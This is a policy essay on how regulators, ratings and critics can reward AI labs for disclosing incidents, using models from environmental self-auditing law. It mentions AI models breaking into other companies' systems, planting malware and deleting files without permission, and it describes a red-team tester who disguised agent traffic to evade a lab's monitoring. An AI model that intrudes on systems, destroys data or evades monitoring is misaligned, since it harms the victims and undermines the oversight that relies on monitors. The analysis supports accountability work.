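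## Scrutiny that does not punish candor

Most of the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 probably fell outside the state reporting laws, so developers will often still be able to choose whether to disclose such incidents. Outsiders can influence that choice without believing more of what developers publish. They can penalize developers less for admitting problems or more for omitting them, and they can ask someone independent to inspect the company. Each of these options has drawbacks and opponents.

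### A smaller fine for companies that confess

Regulators in other fields often punish a company less if it reports its own violation. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbor. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. Let *F* be the full fine, *q* the chance that the authorities catch a violator that stays silent, and *f* the reduced fine for one that confesses. Silence costs *qF* on average, so a violator confesses if

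*f* ≤ *qF*.

Suppose a model belonging to Alder, the imaginary lab, breaks into another company's computers during a test. The full fine is $10 million and the chance of detection is 30 percent, so silence costs Alder $3 million on average. Alder keeps quiet if confessing only reduces the fine to $8 million, but has nothing to gain by hiding the break-in if confessing reduces it to $3 million.

A 70 percent discount need not make companies careless. Suppose Alder could have prevented the break-in by paying $2 million for a better sandbox. Without the discount, it would buy the sandbox because the average fine would be $3 million. With a reduced fine of exactly $3 million, it would make the same choice. Alder would skip the sandbox and confess afterwards only if confessing cost less than $2 million. The authorities also save the money they would have spent finding the companies that now come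 forward.

Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount should shrink as the evidence against a violator grows. When OpenAI named its models, Hugging Face already had detailed logs and had called in the police. If the chance of discovery was 90 percent, a fine of $9 million would have been low enough to prompt a confession. Nobody outside Anthropic had noticed Claude's three break-ins. If the chance of discovery in that case was 10 percent, the fine would have had to be $1 million or less. These figures are invented, but if the chances differed in this way, a regulator who gave both companies the same discount would probably offer Anthropic too little for confessing.

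Kaplow and Shavell thought that, in practice, discounts are often too small to persuade anyone. They also thought that some violators underestimate their chance of being caught, while others know that theirs is low.

AI developers may also stay silent because a fine may be the smallest part of what they lose. Suppose that Alder would lose another $5 million from customers, whether it confessed or the authorities exposed it. Confessing now costs *f* plus $5 million. Silence carries a 30 percent chance of losing $15 million, an expected cost of $4.5 million, so Alder stays silent even if the regulator forgives the whole fine. But if customers punished a confession half as severely as a cover-up, confessing would cost *f* plus $2.5 million, and a reduced fine of $2 million would make it no more expensive than silence. A regulator cannot control how leniently customers and journalists treat a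 confession. It can keep the confession confidential, which spares the company their reaction but tells the public nothing.

### Companies that prefer not to look

Kaplow and Shavell's violators mostly know what they have done, but a lab often finds out only by searching its own records, and it may prefer not to. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied the same reluctance among polluters. In one of their examples, the brewer Coors paid for a costly environmental review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state, which would never have known about the emissions without the review, then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure.

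A search leaves behind documents and employees who know what they contain, which makes detection more likely. Suppose it raises the chance of detection from 15 percent to 30 percent, and the fine is a flat $10 million. A company that has searched and found a violation it cannot afford to fix expects to pay $3 million. A company with the same violation that never searched expects to pay $1.5 million, and also saves the cost of the search. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining the second company more. If its fine were $20 million, both companies would expect to pay $3 million in fines.

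Regulators usually cannot see who has searched, so Pfaff and Sanchirico looked for clues, such as how the violation came to light. In their example, when the authorities catch a company that searched, they find revealing documents 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a company that did not. The table shows how two different fines can then even out the expected cost.

| | Company that searched | Company that did not |
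|---|---|---|
| Chance of being caught with revealing documents | 21% | 3% |
| Chance of being caught without them | 9% | 12% |
| Average fine, at 4/3 of the harm with documents and 8 times the harm without | Equal to the harm | Equal to the harm |

The article gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but its calculations work only if the fine is four thirds. An incriminating memo leads to a lighter fine here because it also shows that somebody at the company investigated, whereas a prosecutor would normally treat such a memo as a reason for a heavier fine.

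Anthropic's review of its old test runs must have left plenty of such documents. Under a rule like this, a lab would pay the heaviest fine if an outsider discovered its break-in and the lab had no record of ever having checked. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that a company searches either fully or not at all, but a real lab could run a token search to qualify for the discount, so the rule would need some way to test how thorough the search was.

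Disclosure is another possible clue, since a company can report only what it has found. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might disclose its milder violations hoping officials will stop looking for the serious ones. So a regulator who reduces penalties for confessing still has reason to doubt that the confession is complete. Similarly, readers of OpenAI's six incidents can decline to punish the company for publishing them and still suspect that there are worse ones.

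### Does leniency excuse the harm?

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered to waive the part of a company's fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if the company had found the violation through a systematic audit. The company had to disclose it unprompted within 10 days and correct it within 60. The offer excluded repeat violations and any that had caused or might cause serious harm. Many states went further, some by granting immunity from penalties and 21 by giving companies a "privilege" that kept audit documents out of evidence.

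Environmental groups argued that many of the state protections let polluters go unpunished. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, tested this claim using data on toxic emissions from industries in different states between 1989 and 2003. They found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, apparently because companies audited themselves more. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because companies had less reason to prevent violations. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), again found that privilege reduced pollution. The environmental groups and their opponents were therefore each partly right, depending on how much protection a state gave.

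*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, another study of self-reporting, found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported their own violations. Those that also committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. These companies may have meant to improve anyway, in which case leniency did not cause the improvement, but regulators were still right to scrutinize them less.

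It is harder to say what privilege would mean for AI. Privilege limits what a court may use, so a lab could publish a full account of a break-in while the victim remained unable to use the lab's internal review in a lawsuit. More labs might then search their records, but victims would be worse off. State laws typically withdrew the privilege from companies that did not diligently correct the violation, which limited the harm.

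The EPA's exclusion of serious harm meets the moral objection most directly, because nobody who causes such harm gets a reduced penalty. But it also removes the reward for confessing in the cases the public most needs to hear about. A compromise is to reduce the punishment but not the compensation owed to victims. A lab that confessed would then still have to pay to repair the systems its model had broken into.

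Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* reports slightly different views from two University of Virginia business professors after the attack on Hugging Face. Timothy Laseter thought the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because reporting them automatically brought punishment or a shutdown. Chris Parker compared AI incidents with product recalls, in which companies need a reason to come forward but also face credible consequences if they fail to act. Parker's view fits the environmental evidence better, since the most forgiving states got more pollution.

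### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can also avoid relying on what developers choose to disclose by placing evaluators inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work. The evaluators could test internal systems, question staff and read incident logs. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work this way.

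METR ran the first trial in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting disguised agent traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have had little chance of spotting this. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR pointing it out. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

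A developer that hosts evaluators no longer decides alone whether to admit a problem, but it still decides whether to let them in, and penalizing disclosure can discourage it from doing so. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that stay out. This could have a "chilling effect" in which fewer developers take part or evaluators see less. The legal fear is reasonable, since a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's forensic report on a data breach at the bank, and a lab's opponents might similarly seek an evaluator's notes.

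Much therefore depends on what the evaluators may publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels, and the most informative is also the hardest to get a developer to accept.

| What the evaluators publish | Risk for the developer | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lowest | Nothing, not even that a review took place |
| A statement of the review's purpose and dates | Low | That someone looked, which may reassure people falsely |
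| A summary of the findings, access and recommendations | Moderate | The conclusions, without the detailed evidence |
| A detailed report | Highest | The evidence and reasoning as well |

They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. The evaluators would control the text and tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which a company could redact only material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a lot, so the evaluators' comment on each redaction would be an important safeguard.

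Practice has been looser. OpenAI had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the report on the Hugging Face attack, except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. METR's broader report on several developers, which included its findings from the Anthropic trial, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This loophole is smaller than it looks if readers infer that blocked findings were bad. A notice that evaluators spent three weeks at Alder, followed by no report, would be as conspicuous as the blank in Jin and colleagues' experiment. But receivers in that experiment were not suspicious enough of the blank, so the clause would still protect some bad results.

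Developers may also object that evaluators will pick up trade secrets, sometimes by overhearing conversations. Company laptops, supervision and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce this risk. Skeptics may worry that evaluators who work in a company's offices for years will become too friendly with its staff. Rotating evaluators would help, but few organizations have enough qualified people to do so.

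Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because an assessment that could not embarrass them would not reassure anyone. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. If every leading lab did the same, the open ones would no longer stand out for their faults, but until then a lab that expects bad findings can decline to take part.

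### Publishing the evidence

An embedded evaluator might still publish only a verdict, and readers would have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing and verification is premature. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies' claims on the subject are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

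Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence, and publishing as much of it as they can. She expects researchers at rival companies to benefit first, because sharing details in private is legally and socially awkward, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have much less to gain from moving fast than the companies' employees do, could then help set standards. If evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, readers can judge them too, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly one.

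This last point should appeal to skeptics of METR's free access to models. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying about what they saw, but they would not have to accept the evaluators' interpretation of it. Someone who strongly doubted METR's conclusion could read the transcripts it quoted and reach a different one.

Cotra concedes that nobody can publish everything. Evaluators have limited time, and companies have secrets to protect. METR's report on the attack included a methods appendix but left out its prompts and code. Publishing evidence also makes disclosure riskier for the company, because anyone can pick out the most damaging passage, as House Democrats did with OpenAI's July update. Cotra's proposal would give skeptics better reasons for their doubts, but a company worried about hostile readers would have more to fear from a full report than from a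 verdict alone.

### Ratings that mark down silence

In the five-grade example, a penalty on silence offset a penalty on disclosure. A public rating can penalize silence without a law, if companies care about their grades. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index comes close to doing this, with a separate category for information sharing. That category's ten indicators include whether a company reports serious incidents, whether it publishes the instructions it gives its models, and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

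| Company | Grade for information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No |
| xAI | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D− | No |
| Mistral | D− | No |

The four companies that did not answer the survey all rank near the bottom. But Z.ai answered it and got the same grade as two of them, so answering alone does not raise a company's grade much.

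Not publishing can also lower a company's grade elsewhere in the Index. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, and the panel graded them D−, D− and F in that category. Much like Milgrom's skeptical buyer, the panel did not assume that an unpublished framework was average. But xAI had published a framework and got only a D, so a company with a weak framework may see little reason to publish it.

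Seven experts each decide how much weight to give each indicator, so there is no fixed deduction for an omission. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. A company's managers therefore cannot calculate how much a missing document lowered their grade or how much publishing it would raise it. A simple published rule, such as giving a missing test the same mark as the worst possible result, would create a clearer incentive, though it would be harsh on small companies.

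The category measures more than openness. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and how it engages with proposed regulation. A company could disclose everything it knows and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, which makes the Index easy to criticize. Mistral objected on different grounds in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, complaining that the approach penalizes open-source work such as its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can inspect a model and add their own safeguards. Publishing the weights is a kind of disclosure, but it doesn't show what Mistral found when it tested the model, or whether it tested the model at all.

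Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, although there was little or no interest in it at first. Tegmark has a stake in the matter, but five of nine companies responding is a real change. It suggests that some companies dislike being publicly listed as not having responded, even when they distrust the people who publish the list.

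The institute has not yet graded the hardest case, because it stopped collecting evidence for the Index on June 3, six weeks before Hugging Face reported the attack. It had just added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them, so a company that announces a break-in could gain marks for information sharing and lose them for the break-in itself. That is reasonable as long as a company that hides a break-in does worse overall. But graders cannot mark down a company for an incident they don't know about, so the Index would encourage disclosure only if they were much harsher on incidents later revealed by a newspaper or a victim.

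### Credit for candor

People who agreed about the danger were divided over how to treat OpenAI after it named its models. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that some observers praised the company for its frankness. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, answered, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," and said he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk.

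Krueger is also one of the seven experts who grade companies for the Safety Index, where reporting incidents counts in a company's favor. The two positions are compatible. A lab deciding whether to disclose a problem compares how people would treat it if it disclosed with how they would treat it if they found out later or never found out. Withholding praise gives up one way of rewarding candor, but it does not make disclosure worse for the lab than concealment. Attacking OpenAI more fiercely than a company that a newspaper had caught hiding the same problem would make disclosure worse.

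Others want outsiders to be much harsher. One advocate, writing for other people worried about AI, argued that these readers treat the labs too much like friends because they know and like many of the employees. The advocate thought the stakes were so high and the incentives so bad that polite questions about the latest report were no longer enough. In this view, labs should get credit for actions that require sacrifice, such as publishing an account of an incident before a third party discovers it or giving up the right to approve what outside evaluators write, but not for reassuring essays or promises to do better. The advocate granted that public pressure may make companies less open, especially if it falls disproportionately on those that disclose more, but still thought there was far too little of it.

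The concession does not defeat the argument, because pressure that falls on every lab gives none of them a reason to disclose less. But applying pressure evenly is hard in practice, because critics need material and the most open labs supply most of it. A critic who reads only what companies publish will end up attacking Anthropic and OpenAI, even when trying to be fair. To scrutinize the other labs, critics have to list what those labs have left out or test their models independently, as Piper did with OpenAI's o3.

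A post that called Anthropic untrustworthy led to a dispute about how to criticize companies. One respondent, who disclosed that about two thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that someone should collect the evidence of shady conduct in one place, but thought that good criticism identifies a standard of behavior and shows where the company fell short of it. "Untrustworthy" does neither, and leaves unclear whether the comparison is with other AI labs or with companies in general. The post's author replied that a blunt verdict is sometimes true. Another commenter complained that the discussion of manners distracted from explicit statements that Anthropic had made and then violated.

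The respondent has the better argument about disclosure. If critics write that Alder promised its model would ask before deleting files, and that the model deleted an employee's files without asking, Alder can fix the model and the criticism will stop. If they write that Alder is untrustworthy, nothing it publishes will help, and it may as well publish less. But the respondent admitted that the demand makes criticism harder to produce. A volunteer may need weeks to document a breach that a company's press office can deny in an afternoon.

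It also matters who sets the standard, because companies have a reason to promise less if critics hold them only to their own promises. The Safety Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. If Cotra is right, nobody yet has a settled standard for the hardest questions about control.

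Standards for disclosure are easier to agree on because they do not depend on unfinished science. Anyone can ask whether a company told the victims promptly, gave the public the dates, and explained what it had left out. If critics expected a company to announce a break-in within a month of learning about it, Anthropic would have met that standard in July, and Google would have broken it. Critics could still condemn Anthropic for running a test in which Claude planted malware on real systems.
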